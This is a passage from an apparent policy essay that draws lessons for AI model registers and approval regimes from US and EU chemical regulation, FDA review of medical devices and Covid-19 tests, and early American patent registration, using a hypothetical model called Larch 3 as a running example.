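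TSCA also generally barred EPA from sharing confidential data with state regulators or foreign governments. In one study, Illinois officials got access to the data with the help of EPA and chemical companies, and found firms that had reported to EPA but apparently had not filed required reports with the state. If an AI register is mostly confidential, as McKernon and colleagues propose, the law should at least let its staff share filings with other regulators who can keep them confidential. Otherwise, regulators in New York could miss a warning that the European Commission already has.

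### The asbestos ban

EPA had plenty of information when it tried to ban asbestos, so the attempt is a good test of whether better information would have solved the agency's problems. It began work in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1986 the agency concluded that asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer, posed an unreasonable risk. In 1989 it banned almost all products containing asbestos, in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, and cost $450 million to $800 million, which works out to roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

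Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, sent the ban back to EPA in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court accepted that asbestos is toxic. Its main objection was that TSCA directed EPA to choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would adequately protect people, and EPA had not shown that the ban was that requirement. EPA had compared a world with no further rules under TSCA with a world in which nobody made asbestos. The court said EPA should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each step. A ban could stand only if nothing milder would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

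The judges had other objections, and some were reasonable. EPA had counted the lives saved only up to 2000, although a twenty-year-old who started work in 1991 could be at risk for decades after that. It had refused to consider the harm from substitutes, even though some also cause cancer. Its ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. A more careful analysis might have preserved much of the asbestos ban. But if a regulator has to work out the cost of every milder alternative before it can ban a well-known carcinogen, it won't ban many chemicals that are less well understood.

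After the ruling, EPA gave up trying. Rothschild (2024) writes that people came to regard TSCA as a "dead letter." Only a small part of the asbestos rule survived. It bans new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, but companies could continue many existing uses.

EPA lost on the standard of proof after twelve years of work, so a register could not have saved the ban. This is a problem for the argument that governments should collect information about AI first and decide on stronger powers later. A complete file on Larch 3 would be of little use to officials if they had to show that nothing milder than withdrawing it would be enough. Legislators who create an AI register should decide at the same time what evidence officials will need to act on a filing.

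### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress took 40 years to rewrite TSCA. Since June 2016, EPA has had to make a formal finding on the risk of each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it, so a company can no longer go ahead just because EPA hasn't objected. The amendments also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and let EPA order tests without first finding that a chemical might be dangerous. For chemicals already on sale, EPA must now complete a series of risk evaluations with deadlines.

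Congress also required companies to confirm which of the listed chemicals they still made or used. In 2019, EPA announced that fewer than half of the roughly 86,000 chemicals on the inventory were in commerce.

The duty to make a finding has caused long delays. According to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), EPA typically met the initial 90-day deadline for less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The volume of notices doesn't explain the delays, because it had fallen. Companies submitted roughly 1,200 notices a year before 2005, while EPA received 2,623 from the 2016 reform to November 2024, or a little over 300 a year, along with a similar number of exemption requests. The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of filing, but the difference is large enough to suggest that deciding takes far more work than letting a deadline pass.

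Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 had experienced delays. Some complained that slow reviews gave an advantage to existing chemicals, which customers could buy immediately. GAO warns that the group is too small to represent the industry, but the complaint makes sense. A new chemical that is safer than the one it would replace helps nobody while it awaits review. An AI approval law that exempted models already on sale would have the same effect if Larch had to keep selling Larch 3 while officials considered a safer Larch 4.

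EPA has also been late with the older chemicals. For the first ten it had to evaluate, the agency decided on time what each evaluation would cover, but then missed all but one of the later deadlines. These findings come from a 2023 GAO report, as summarised by Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that specialises in chemical regulation.

But the reform did allow EPA to try again. In March 2024 it banned the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, 35 years after its first ban. Two months later it issued a rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. That rule was soon challenged in the same court as the 1989 asbestos ban.

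### The courts and Congress since 2025

The methylene chloride case was the first challenge to one of the new restrictions that the 2016 law requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). EPA divided the solvent's applications into 53 uses and found in 2020 that 47 of them posed an unreasonable risk to health (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*, 2026). The 2024 rule banned 40 uses and set strict limits on the other 13 (Jones, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, 2026).

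After the change of administration, EPA told the court that it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule and the risk finding behind it. The judges held that EPA should have assessed the risk of each use separately, and that it had no good evidence for assuming that workers wore no protective equipment.

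The 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" test but kept the requirement for "substantial evidence". Bergeson's *The East Fork Decision* (2026) stresses that this standard is stricter than the one most federal agencies must meet. EPA must now start again on a solvent it had been evaluating for years, and the bans and limits in the 2024 rule no longer apply.

Courts have also faulted EPA for doing too little. In May 2026 a different appeals court sent back EPA's rule on a flame retardant called decaBDE. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*, the agency hadn't dealt properly with exposure through waste, recycling and sewage sludge. The rule stays in force while EPA reconsiders it. A third case, over a rule on a dry-cleaning solvent, has been on hold since December 2025 so that EPA can revise that rule (Bloomberg Law's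 *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule*, 2025).

Congress may change the Act again. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reported in August that more than 30 scientists and health advocates had asked senators not to weaken the Act. In mid-November, Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* still listed the prospects for legislation as a topic for a December industry meeting. Aidala (2026) notes in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Their victory should make it harder to loosen the Act after January.

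A register is easier to set up than an approval system, but it still needs a government that wants the information. Even simple reporting requirements can be delayed. EPA has repeatedly postponed a rule that would make companies report what they know about PFAS, the long-lasting substances often called "forever chemicals". In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic bill to prevent another delay, Borst reported in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (2026).

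### "No data, no market"

Europe once had much the same problem as the United States. Its regulators listed about 100,000 chemicals on sale by 1981 and required tests only for newer ones. From 1993 national authorities had to assess the older chemicals that worried them most, but they chose only about 140 in more than a decade.

The EU replaced this system in 2007 with a regulation called REACH, short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit specified data. The rule covers both old and new substances, although the last deadline for registering old ones was in 2018.

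The data requirements increase with the amount. At one tonne, a company supplies basic facts about the substance and some simple hazard tests. At 10 tonnes, it must also submit a chemical safety report, which assesses how people could use the substance safely. Above 100 tonnes, and again above 1,000, the law adds longer and more expensive studies, such as tests for effects on reproduction. Companies that register the same substance must share data from animal tests to avoid repeating them.

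A company can leave out a test if it gives an accepted scientific reason. For instance, it may argue that results from a very similar chemical make the test unnecessary. This saves money and reduces animal testing, but it also lets the company complete that part of the form without providing the study normally required.

At registration, the agency checks only that a file is complete. It normally has three weeks to confirm that the required pieces are present and the company has paid. REACH specifically excludes "an assessment of the quality or the adequacy of any data" from this check. For several years the agency relied mainly on software, but in 2016 its staff began checking parts of the files by hand because the software couldn't detect entries with no useful content.

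The agency reviews quality later, through a *compliance check* of some of the files. The law originally required it to check at least 5% of them. In 2020 the EU raised this to 20%, with a deadline at the end of 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes and at the end of 2027 for smaller amounts. If officials find a gap, they can order the company to supply the missing study by a set date. They don't first have to show that the substance is probably dangerous, the step that stopped EPA for so long.

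### What the German auditors found

In a study for the German Environment Agency, published in 2015, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment tested how well this worked. Its scientists went through more than 1,800 files on substances that companies made or imported in amounts of at least 1,000 tonnes a year, which were nearly all such files available at the time.

The scientists used a fixed series of questions to judge each file on several subjects, including genetic damage, harm to reproduction, toxicity to water life and build-up in animals. An entry passed if the required study was there and failed if it was missing without an adequate reason. They classed an entry as "complex" if the company had argued for leaving out the study and the argument needed closer examination.

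About 58% of the files failed on at least one subject. Most of the others contained complex entries. The institute examined these entries in a second study in 2018 and rejected many of the companies' arguments. The files covered the substances with the strictest data requirements, and most of the companies were large enough to afford the tests.

A company whose file lacked a required study still sold thousands of tonnes of the substance under an official registration number. The missing study doesn't mean that the substance is dangerous. The completeness check let these files through because it was never meant to catch such gaps.

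The EU's agency has also found gaps in most of the files it has checked, but it often chooses files that look weak, so its results can't be used to estimate the share of all files that have gaps. By the end of 2023 it had checked about 20% of full registrations, which was its first target. Orders to fill the gaps are slow to take effect because companies may comment on a draft, national authorities can propose changes, and a long animal study can take years. If a company ignores an order, its national government has to enforce it.

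These results are poor, but they look better than the American ones. EPA found no public data on any of six basic subjects for 43% of its high-volume chemicals. In Europe, the usual problem is that a file is missing some studies from a much longer list, and officials have the legal power to request them.

### From a file to a restriction

European regulators have used companies' filings to restrict chemicals. In 2013 the Netherlands proposed limits on NMP, a solvent that can harm unborn children. Its officials drew on filings about how workers used the solvent and how much they might inhale or absorb through the skin. Under the restriction the EU adopted in 2018, companies may keep selling NMP only if they use a common exposure limit of 14.4 milligrams per cubic metre of air in their safety reports and make sure workers stay below it. Without the filings, officials would have had to collect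 much of that information themselves, and might not have known which companies to ask.

It still took about five years from proposal to law. For most restrictions, the authorities must show that the risk is unacceptable, as in the United States. REACH reverses the burden of proof only for a list of especially worrying substances. After a set date, nobody may use one of these without permission, and a company seeking permission must show either that it can control the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

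Registration files don't help regulators much with products that never had to be registered. REACH exempts most polymers, such as plastics. When five countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS in 2023, they had to gather much of their evidence elsewhere, because many of these substances were polymers or were sold in amounts below the one-tonne threshold. A computation threshold for AI would likewise leave regulators without files on small models.

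REACH also gives the agency no clear power to cancel a registration for inadequate data. The European Commission promised a revision in 2020 and later considered letting the agency revoke such registrations and making all registrations expire after ten years. The Commission's own review board rejected the supporting analysis in September 2025, and the Commission had still not published a proposal at the end of that year.

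The table compares the three systems.

| | US, 1976 to 2016 | US since 2016 | EU under REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data with a new filing | Whatever the company has | Whatever the company has, unless EPA orders more | Set tests that increase with tonnage |
| If officials say nothing | Company proceeds | Company waits | Company proceeds after the completeness check |
| Chemicals already on sale | Listed without review | EPA evaluates them in turn | Same data requirements, phased in by 2018 |
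| What officials need to demand a test | A finding of possible risk or high exposure | A stated need for the data | A gap in the required data |
| What officials need to restrict a chemical | Proof of unreasonable risk, and the least burdensome remedy | Proof of unreasonable risk | Proof of unacceptable risk, except for substances that need permission |
| Power to cancel a filing with poor data | None | None once EPA has cleared the chemical | No clear power |

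### What this means for an AI register

The American inventory existed for decades without producing much oversight of the chemicals on it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes, like Hadfield, that a register will lead to stronger regulation. It may have helped reform indirectly, since auditors could count the untested chemicals and Congress could read the totals. But Congress took 11 years to provide the stronger powers that GAO recommended in 2005, and AI developers could release dozens of generations of models in that time.

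REACH is a better precedent for anyone who wants to start with filings, mainly because the law specifies which tests a file must contain. New York's AI register has no such requirement. The EU's AI Act is closer to REACH because developers of the most powerful models must test them, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents don't give it enough information.

An AI regulator would also have far fewer files to examine than a chemicals agency. Europe's officials check a fifth of their chemicals files because more than 20,000 substances are registered. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted only about 30 models above the EU's AI threshold, and a regulator could examine every file even if there were several times as many. If officials announced that they would check only a sample, some developers would risk submitting inadequate files.

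The harder problem is that a developer can change a model after filing, whereas a chemical stays the same. Larch reports in its filing that safeguards on Larch 3 fail one time in twenty. In April Larch might retrain the model to stop it refusing harmless chemistry questions, and the failure rate might rise to one in eight. The filing would still give the rate for the old version, which nobody could use any more.

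McKernon and colleagues would have Larch update its entry twice a year, so the wrong figure could go uncorrected for months. Their rule for when a new version needs a full entry might not help, because retraining needn't make the model bigger. A better rule would copy EPA's "significant new use" notices but apply to every registered model from the start. Larch would have to file again whenever it changed the safeguards, gave the model new tools or retrained it on a subject the tests cover.

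Officials also need to know exactly which system a test result describes. Larch could include a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in them. It would also have to list the filters and tools running during the test, because changing those can make the same weights safer or more dangerous. Officials could use the fingerprint to check whether the model on sale differed from the one in the file, but they would have to repeat the test to find out whether any difference mattered. Larch should therefore keep a copy of each version it has tested.

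Repeating a test is much easier for AI than for chemicals. A toxicity study can take more than a year, while an automated test can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. Larch could rerun the automated tests before each update. Some AI tests are slower, especially those that need human experts, and Larch couldn't repeat them after every small change, but it could rerun them on a fixed schedule.

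The law should also make a registration lapse if the developer misses one of those dates. Under TSCA, a company lost nothing when its file became outdated, and it didn't have to submit a new one until officials found out and wrote a rule requiring it. If Larch's registration expired every six months unless it sent in current results, Larch would have a reason to send them on time.

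## Does merit review catch what registration lets through? Evidence from medical devices

EPA did more about the chemicals it could hold back than about those already on sale, but we can't tell from its record how many of the unexamined ones would have failed a proper test. Medical devices offer better evidence. The FDA applies several levels of scrutiny to them, and in the spring of 2020 it changed the level for Covid-19 antibody tests within seven weeks. Companies could at first sell the tests after notifying the agency, which then told them to apply for authorisation. Government scientists also checked many of the tests. This was the closest thing yet to a trial of notification against merit review, and notification did badly. The FDA's handling of other Covid-19 tests shows the drawbacks review can have.

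### Three levels of scrutiny

Companies that make medical devices for the American market must generally register their factories with the FDA and list their products. The FDA does not review many low-risk products, such as tongue depressors, before they are sold. Officials know which companies to inspect but have not evaluated these products, although some sellers advertise "FDA registered" as if they had.

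Most moderate-risk devices need *510(k) clearance*. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. It generally doesn't have to run a clinical trial, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*. Although the process is officially called "premarket notification", it is a form of merit review because the company has to wait for an answer. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take another route, called De Novo.

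High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, normally need *premarket approval*. The company must provide reasonable assurance, usually with evidence from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. The FDA has 180 days to review an application but generally takes longer. High-risk devices make up about 1% of the nearly 3,000 devices the agency authorises each year, according to *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023).

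Most applications succeed at either level of FDA review. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review of research, cites GAO figures for 2003 to 2007. The FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 510(k) submissions for low- and moderate-risk devices, and approved 78% of 217 original applications for premarket approval. It also cleared 228 high-risk devices through the easier 510(k) route. GAO thought the FDA should either move such devices to a lower risk class or require premarket approval for them.

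### Antibody tests sold on notice

An antibody test looks for signs of past infection in the blood and can't diagnose a current one. On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation so that its reviewers could concentrate on diagnostic tests. A company had to check its test's accuracy, notify the FDA and warn users that the agency hadn't reviewed the test. The policy limited use to laboratories certified for complex testing, whose staff had the expertise to choose a suitable product.

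Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had notified the FDA, Fierce Biotech reported. By the end of April, 164 commercial tests were on the market, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS).

West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021), in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, found that sellers of the tests included firms known for scar lotions and "male enhancement powder". One company, Bodysphere, falsely claimed that the FDA had authorised its test. Honest sellers could benefit too, because the FDA listed tests on its website after companies had notified the agency. West and colleagues argue that this confused buyers and gave unchecked tests unearned legitimacy.

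Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a *specificity* of 97%, meaning that 97 of every 100 people without antibodies would correctly test negative. West and colleagues put the real figure close to 20%, so about 80 of those 100 would have falsely tested positive. Anyone who took such a result as proof of immunity might have stopped taking precautions.

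Britain, Spain, Slovakia and Denmark also bought faulty tests, so the American policy didn't create the supply of them. Demand was high because politicians had presented antibody testing as a way to reopen the economy. But the policy removed the step at which officials could have stopped a bad test from reaching American buyers.

### What independent testing found

In April the FDA and other agencies arranged for the National Cancer Institute (NCI) to evaluate antibody tests. The institute tried them on 30 frozen blood samples with antibodies and 80 without, according to Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). The federal government had never before tested such products itself to help the FDA decide whether to authorise them.

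By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorisation requests for antibody tests NCI had evaluated lacked adequate performance data. Some of these tests went to NCI because the FDA already wanted more data on them, so the failure rate for all antibody tests may have been lower. It was still far too high, given that every maker had promised to check its test's accuracy.

On 4 May the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for emergency authorisation within ten business days. Emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval, with an application of 100 to 200 pages instead of about 2,000. The agency also published accuracy targets, under which a test should detect antibodies in at least 90% of the samples that contain them and give a negative result for at least 95% of those that don't. Shah and Shuren's *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*,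 written that day, reports that the agency had authorised only 12 antibody tests by then.

The May policy was stricter, but companies could keep selling tests without approval while the FDA considered their applications. One test stayed on the FDA's list for 359 days before the agency refused it, according to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022). FDA staff checked waiting applications for obvious problems, but officials told GAO that this gave no assurance of accuracy. In November 2021 the agency stopped adding tests to its lists and said it expected new tests to be authorised before use.

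The FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list by November 2020 and 268 by the end of July 2021. Some had serious problems that their makers hadn't fixed promptly, and others were removed because the company never applied for authorisation. The 268 therefore can't be read as a count of inaccurate tests. Some companies probably withdrew because they knew their data were poor, while others may have decided that the market no longer justified the paperwork. By the end of 2021 the FDA had authorised 87 tests for antibodies and other immune responses.

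Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its work on diagnostic tests, reviewed the episode in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. They concluded that the agency should never have let antibody tests on the market without review. They wrote that other factors might have contributed to the flood of bad products, but that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". They were criticising their own agency's decision, which partly offsets the concern that regulators might favour more regulation.

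Authorisation didn't make a test reliable for every purpose. Suppose 1,000 people take a test that just meets the FDA's targets, and 50 of them have had Covid-19. The test will identify 45 of the 50, but it will give false positives to about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the people who test positive will never have had the disease. Such a test may be good enough for estimating how far a virus has spread, because researchers can correct for the errors, but it is a poor basis for telling someone they are immune. A reviewer therefore has to decide what a product is for before deciding whether it is accurate enough.

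The panel was also small. A test that really detects 80% of past infections has about a one in eight chance of meeting the 90% target by detecting at least 27 of the 30 positive samples. With 100 positive samples, as West and colleagues recommend, that chance would be less than 1%. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by trying only a few attacks on a model's safeguards. Larch 3, the imaginary model whose safeguards fail once in 20 dangerous requests, would have about a 36% chance of blocking all of the first 20.

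### Why diagnostic tests went differently

The FDA also let companies sell diagnostic tests after notifying it, but required them to apply for authorisation within 15 business days. Few commercial manufacturers used this option, and most applied before selling. According to Shuren and Stenzel, false claims and falsified data were much less common among diagnostic tests than among antibody tests.

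Manufacturers may have had commercial reasons to seek authorisation first. Authorisation qualified them for protection against some lawsuits, and one developer told the HHS Office of Inspector General that insurers wouldn't pay for its test without authorisation. Legislators could give AI developers a similar reason, for instance by reserving government contracts for models that have passed an independent review. This wouldn't stop a reckless developer with other customers, but it would encourage careful ones to submit to review before the law required it.

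Laboratories that developed diagnostic tests for their own use were more willing to use notification. By 11 May, 245 had told the FDA that they were testing patients under the policy. The agency later analysed 125 applications from laboratories and found design or validation problems in 82 of the tests (66%). These laboratories had qualified staff and had promised to validate their tests, so lack of expertise can't explain all the failures.

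The FDA helped the laboratories correct the problems and refused only a few of the tests. But some patients may have received wrong results in the weeks or months before anyone read the applications. The inspector general couldn't determine how often people used the faulty tests or how the tests affected public health.

### What the early limits cost

Review had already failed in a different way that February. On the 4th, the FDA authorised a diagnostic test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one day after receiving the complete application. By the 10th, ten public health laboratories had reported that part of the test didn't work. An FDA official later concluded that the design was sound but that contamination during manufacturing had spoiled the kits. The reviewers could not have predicted this from the application.

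No other test had authorisation until 29 February. The FDA had assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were using the CDC test, and did not learn until 21 February that only seven were. The laboratories' association wrote three days later to ask that some laboratories be allowed to use their own tests. The FDA agreed on 29 February, and seven laboratories came forward within a week. One later withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had design or validation problems.

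The authorisation rule was only one cause of the delay. The FDA told GAO that no developer besides CDC had submitted clinical validation data until the end of February. Virus samples were scarce, and many laboratories didn't know they could apply. Still, two organisations that GAO consulted thought the rule might have held back testing when the country needed it most. Nobody knows how many infections earlier testing would have prevented. But in an epidemic, a bad test may be better than none if doctors know its limits. Antibody tests were less urgent, so there was less harm in making their manufacturers wait.

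The FDA then received far more applications than it could handle. Its microbiology staff normally processed around 100 applications for diagnostic products a year, but it received nearly 3,400 requests to authorize Covid-19 tests between February 2020 and December 2021. The average review time rose from 3 days in March 2020 to 65 days by the end of 2021, and reached 101 days for antibody tests. At one point only two people in the microbiology division were working on anything other than Covid-19, which delayed reviews of other diagnostic devices.

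Much of this time went on poor applications, and one senior reviewer estimated that 80% of applications needed revision. The FDA also changed its requirements as it learned more. It had revised one application template six times by the end of May 2020, and a developer that had followed an earlier version might have to repeat its experiments.

Experienced companies were much more likely to win authorisation. In the inspector general's survey, 20 of the 22 developers that had previously gone through both emergency authorisation and ordinary device review won authorisation for their first Covid-19 test, compared with only 64 of the 159 developers with no experience. Experienced companies may have made better tests, but the gap is large enough to support the fear that complicated rules favour established firms.

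Shuren and Stenzel proposed creating the capacity for independent testing before the next outbreak, which would reduce the delay without giving up the review. This approach suits AI even better than medical tests, because a regulator can build its tests and practise them on existing models, but can't collect blood samples from survivors of a new disease before it appears.

### Counting recalls

The antibody episode is only one case. Researchers have also compared how often companies recall devices that went through different levels of review. A recall can remove a product from use or merely correct it. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Of these, 80 (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance and eight (7%) involved devices exempt from review. Thirteen of the 80 cleared devices were in the high-risk class that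 normally needs full approval.

These figures don't adjust for how many more devices use 510(k) than full approval. In GAO's figures for 2003 to 2007, 510(k) submissions outnumbered original applications for full approval by about 60 to one. They therefore made up around 98% of new applications, but 510(k) devices accounted for a smaller share of the most serious recalls.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, found the same pattern in 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Although 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), devices with full approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and their rate of high-risk recall was 7.3 times as high.

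The FDA requires full approval for devices that can kill someone if they fail, and a fault in a pacemaker is much more likely to justify an urgent recall than a fault in a thermometer. Recall rates for the two routes therefore don't show that approval makes devices more dangerous, and they can't show what would have happened to the same pacemakers under lighter review.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A company may recall a device over a labelling error that hurt nobody, while a dangerous product stays in use because nobody has noticed the problem. West and colleagues found that by spring 2021 the FDA had barred 240 antibody tests from distribution without any recall of those already sold. A study that counted only recalls could have missed all of these tests.

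In a 2016 *BMJ* paper, Hwang and colleagues compared 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices, all approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010, by whether they were approved first there or in the United States, where the rules were different. European law at the time let private bodies, chosen and paid by the manufacturer, approve a device without proof that it was effective. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the devices, the rate was about three times as high for the European group.

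Companies choose where to launch and may have taken their less proven devices to Europe, which could explain some of the gap. Hwang's study is still better evidence for strict review than the American comparisons, in which the FDA sends the riskiest products to the strictest reviewers. The study is also a reason to worry about letting AI developers choose and pay their own testers.

Comparison with a predicate is also unreliable when the predicate itself is unsafe. Kadakia and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) studied 510(k) devices with the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. A device was about six times as likely to have such a recall if its predicate had also had one. An AI regulator that had cleared Larch 3 because it resembled Larch 2 should therefore reopen that decision if Larch 2 proves dangerous.

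### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA already reviews many AI-enabled medical devices, especially software that helps doctors read scans. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices, or 4.8%, had been recalled. Half of the recalls came within 1.2 years of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had gone through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, as had most AI devices generally. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study.

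The last figure is suggestive, but it means little without a comparison with devices that were not recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a June 2026 cohort study, modelled recall risk across AI devices. Missing information about clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk. The study found few formal withdrawals from the market, so most of the evidence concerns voluntary recalls.

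Missing studies may matter more for AI because two programs that look for the same kind of tumour can seem equivalent on paper, yet one may miss many more tumours in a hospital with different scanners or older patients. Comparing their descriptions won't reveal this, but a study in several hospitals might. The finding also suggests that simple filings could help an official with too many files to read decide where to start. A clerk can identify the files that contain no clinical study without judging the software, and the official could read those first.

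### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers often change devices after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* followed 373 devices with full approval and counted 10,766 later applications for changes, an average of 29 per device. Devices with more changes had more recalls. Some changes may have introduced faults, but faulty devices also need more changes to fix them, so the study can't show that the changes caused the recalls.

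Reviewing every version separately would be impractical for software that a company retrains every few weeks. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method.

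A company might plan to retrain its tumour software on images from new types of scanner. Under the plan, it could release an update only if the new version found at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of scans. If it wanted the software to detect a different disease, it would have to apply again. A competitor that used the device as a predicate would have to compare its product with the version before any planned changes. Otherwise, each new device could be compared with a version that officials had never examined.

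Larch could use such a plan for the April update that stopped Larch 3 from refusing harmless chemistry questions. The plan would require Larch to repeat the safeguard test and hold back the update if more than one dangerous request in 20 got through. While the old version was still on sale, Larch would discover that the rate had risen to one in eight.

But medical software usually has a narrow purpose, while a general-purpose model can gain abilities that its developer didn't intend. A plan for Larch 3 would need to include tests for dangers unrelated to the planned change, and to require a new review if any result became much worse. Larch would also run the tests itself, as antibody test makers did in March 2020. The regulator should therefore keep some test questions secret and rerun the tests on a sample of updates, which would take much less time than reviewing every version from the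 beginning.

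## Is it worth examining everything? Evidence from patents

Any faulty Covid-19 test on sale could mislead a patient, so the FDA had good reason to check them all. Checking every patent application is harder to justify. A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years, but most owners never try. Many patent offices still pay examiners to search earlier inventions and decide whether each application describes something new and not obvious. Some legal scholars think this wastes money. They would do less checking at the start, or none, and examine a patent closely only when somebody disputes it.

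### Forty-three years of American registration

The United States has tried both merit review and registration for patents. Under its first patent law, passed in 1790, the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General decided together whether an invention was "sufficiently useful and important". They sometimes refused patents. All three had more pressing duties, and in 1793 Congress replaced the board with a system very close to registration.

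The State Department took the new law to mean that it could check only the paperwork and the fee. In *Senate Report Accompanying Senate Bill No. 239*, written for a committee on the Patent Office in April 1836, Ruggles suspected that officials had been reluctant to use a power that Congress hadn't clearly given them. Whatever the reason, anyone who filled in the forms correctly got a patent.

Senator John Ruggles of Maine described what followed. Many patents were void because they overlapped with each other or covered things the public already used, and lawsuits multiplied. Some people copied a machine on display in the office's model room, changed a detail and applied for their own patent in the room next door. They then travelled the country selling the rights by state, county and township. Others patented something already in common use and threatened its users until they paid. Buyers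 and users gave in because the patent carried the government's seal. France later tried to reduce this problem by requiring owners who advertised a patent to add "without government guarantee".

Registration had become very popular by then. The office issued an average of 26 patents a year in the 1790s and 776 in 1835. In the first three months of 1836 it issued 274, more than in its whole first decade.

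Low fees were probably a major cause of this. An American patent cost about $30, while an English one cost $585. England didn't examine inventions for novelty either, yet it granted only about 145 patents a year in the 1820s. Higher American fees might therefore have reduced the number of patents, but they would also have kept out poor inventors, and a swindler who expected to make thousands of dollars would still have paid.

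Ruggles had a personal stake in the patent system. He was an inventor, and received patent number 1 under the new system that July. His report estimates that Americans paid several hundred thousand dollars a year for void patents, but doesn't explain where the figure came from.

The *Patent Act of 1836* created a Patent Office under a commissioner, whose staff examined each application. The *Journal of the Franklin Institute* explained in November 1837 that the office could refuse an invention that was old, trifling or contrary to the laws of nature, but not one that an examiner merely thought worthless. The examiners therefore did not have to predict which inventions would succeed, unlike the state officials who judged Apple's shares.

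The office issued only about 430 patents in 1837. Examination must have stopped some applications and discouraged others, but a financial panic that spring also hurt business. Because the law changed for the whole country at once, nobody can separate the two effects with much confidence. Economic historians have found a large trade in patents later in the century. Naomi Lamoreaux and Kenneth Sokoloff partly credit examination, because buyers could be more confident that a patent would hold up. That is plausible, though railways and industrial growth would have increased the trade anyway.

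### Lemley's arithmetic

The best-known modern argument against examining every patent more closely is economic. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), law professor Mark Lemley pointed out that American examiners spent an average of only 18 hours on an application, spread over two or three years. Examiners missed a lot, and courts struck down 46% of the patents whose validity they ruled on. Lemley still thought the office was right not to spend much more.

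Lemley's reason was that very few patents matter. At most 2% ever end up in a lawsuit, and less than 0.2% go to trial. Nearly two-thirds of owners let their patents lapse early because they don't think the patents are worth the renewal fees. He guessed that about 5% of patents end up in a lawsuit or earn royalties, and admitted that nobody had good figures on royalties.

The basic argument fits in one line. Let *c* be the cost of examining one filing thoroughly, *p* the share of filings that end in a dispute, and *d* the cost of settling one dispute properly. Waiting for disputes is cheaper if

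*c* > *p* × *d*

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications. Examining each one thoroughly would cost $10,000, or $10 million in total. If the office instead waited for disputes, and 5% of applications led to one costing $100,000, the total would be $5 million. Waiting would save half the money, even though each dispute costs ten times as much as an examination.

This leaves out the harm a bad patent does before anyone strikes it down. Let *b* be the share of filings that an examiner would have stopped, and *h* the average harm that each of those does in the meantime. Waiting is then cheaper only if

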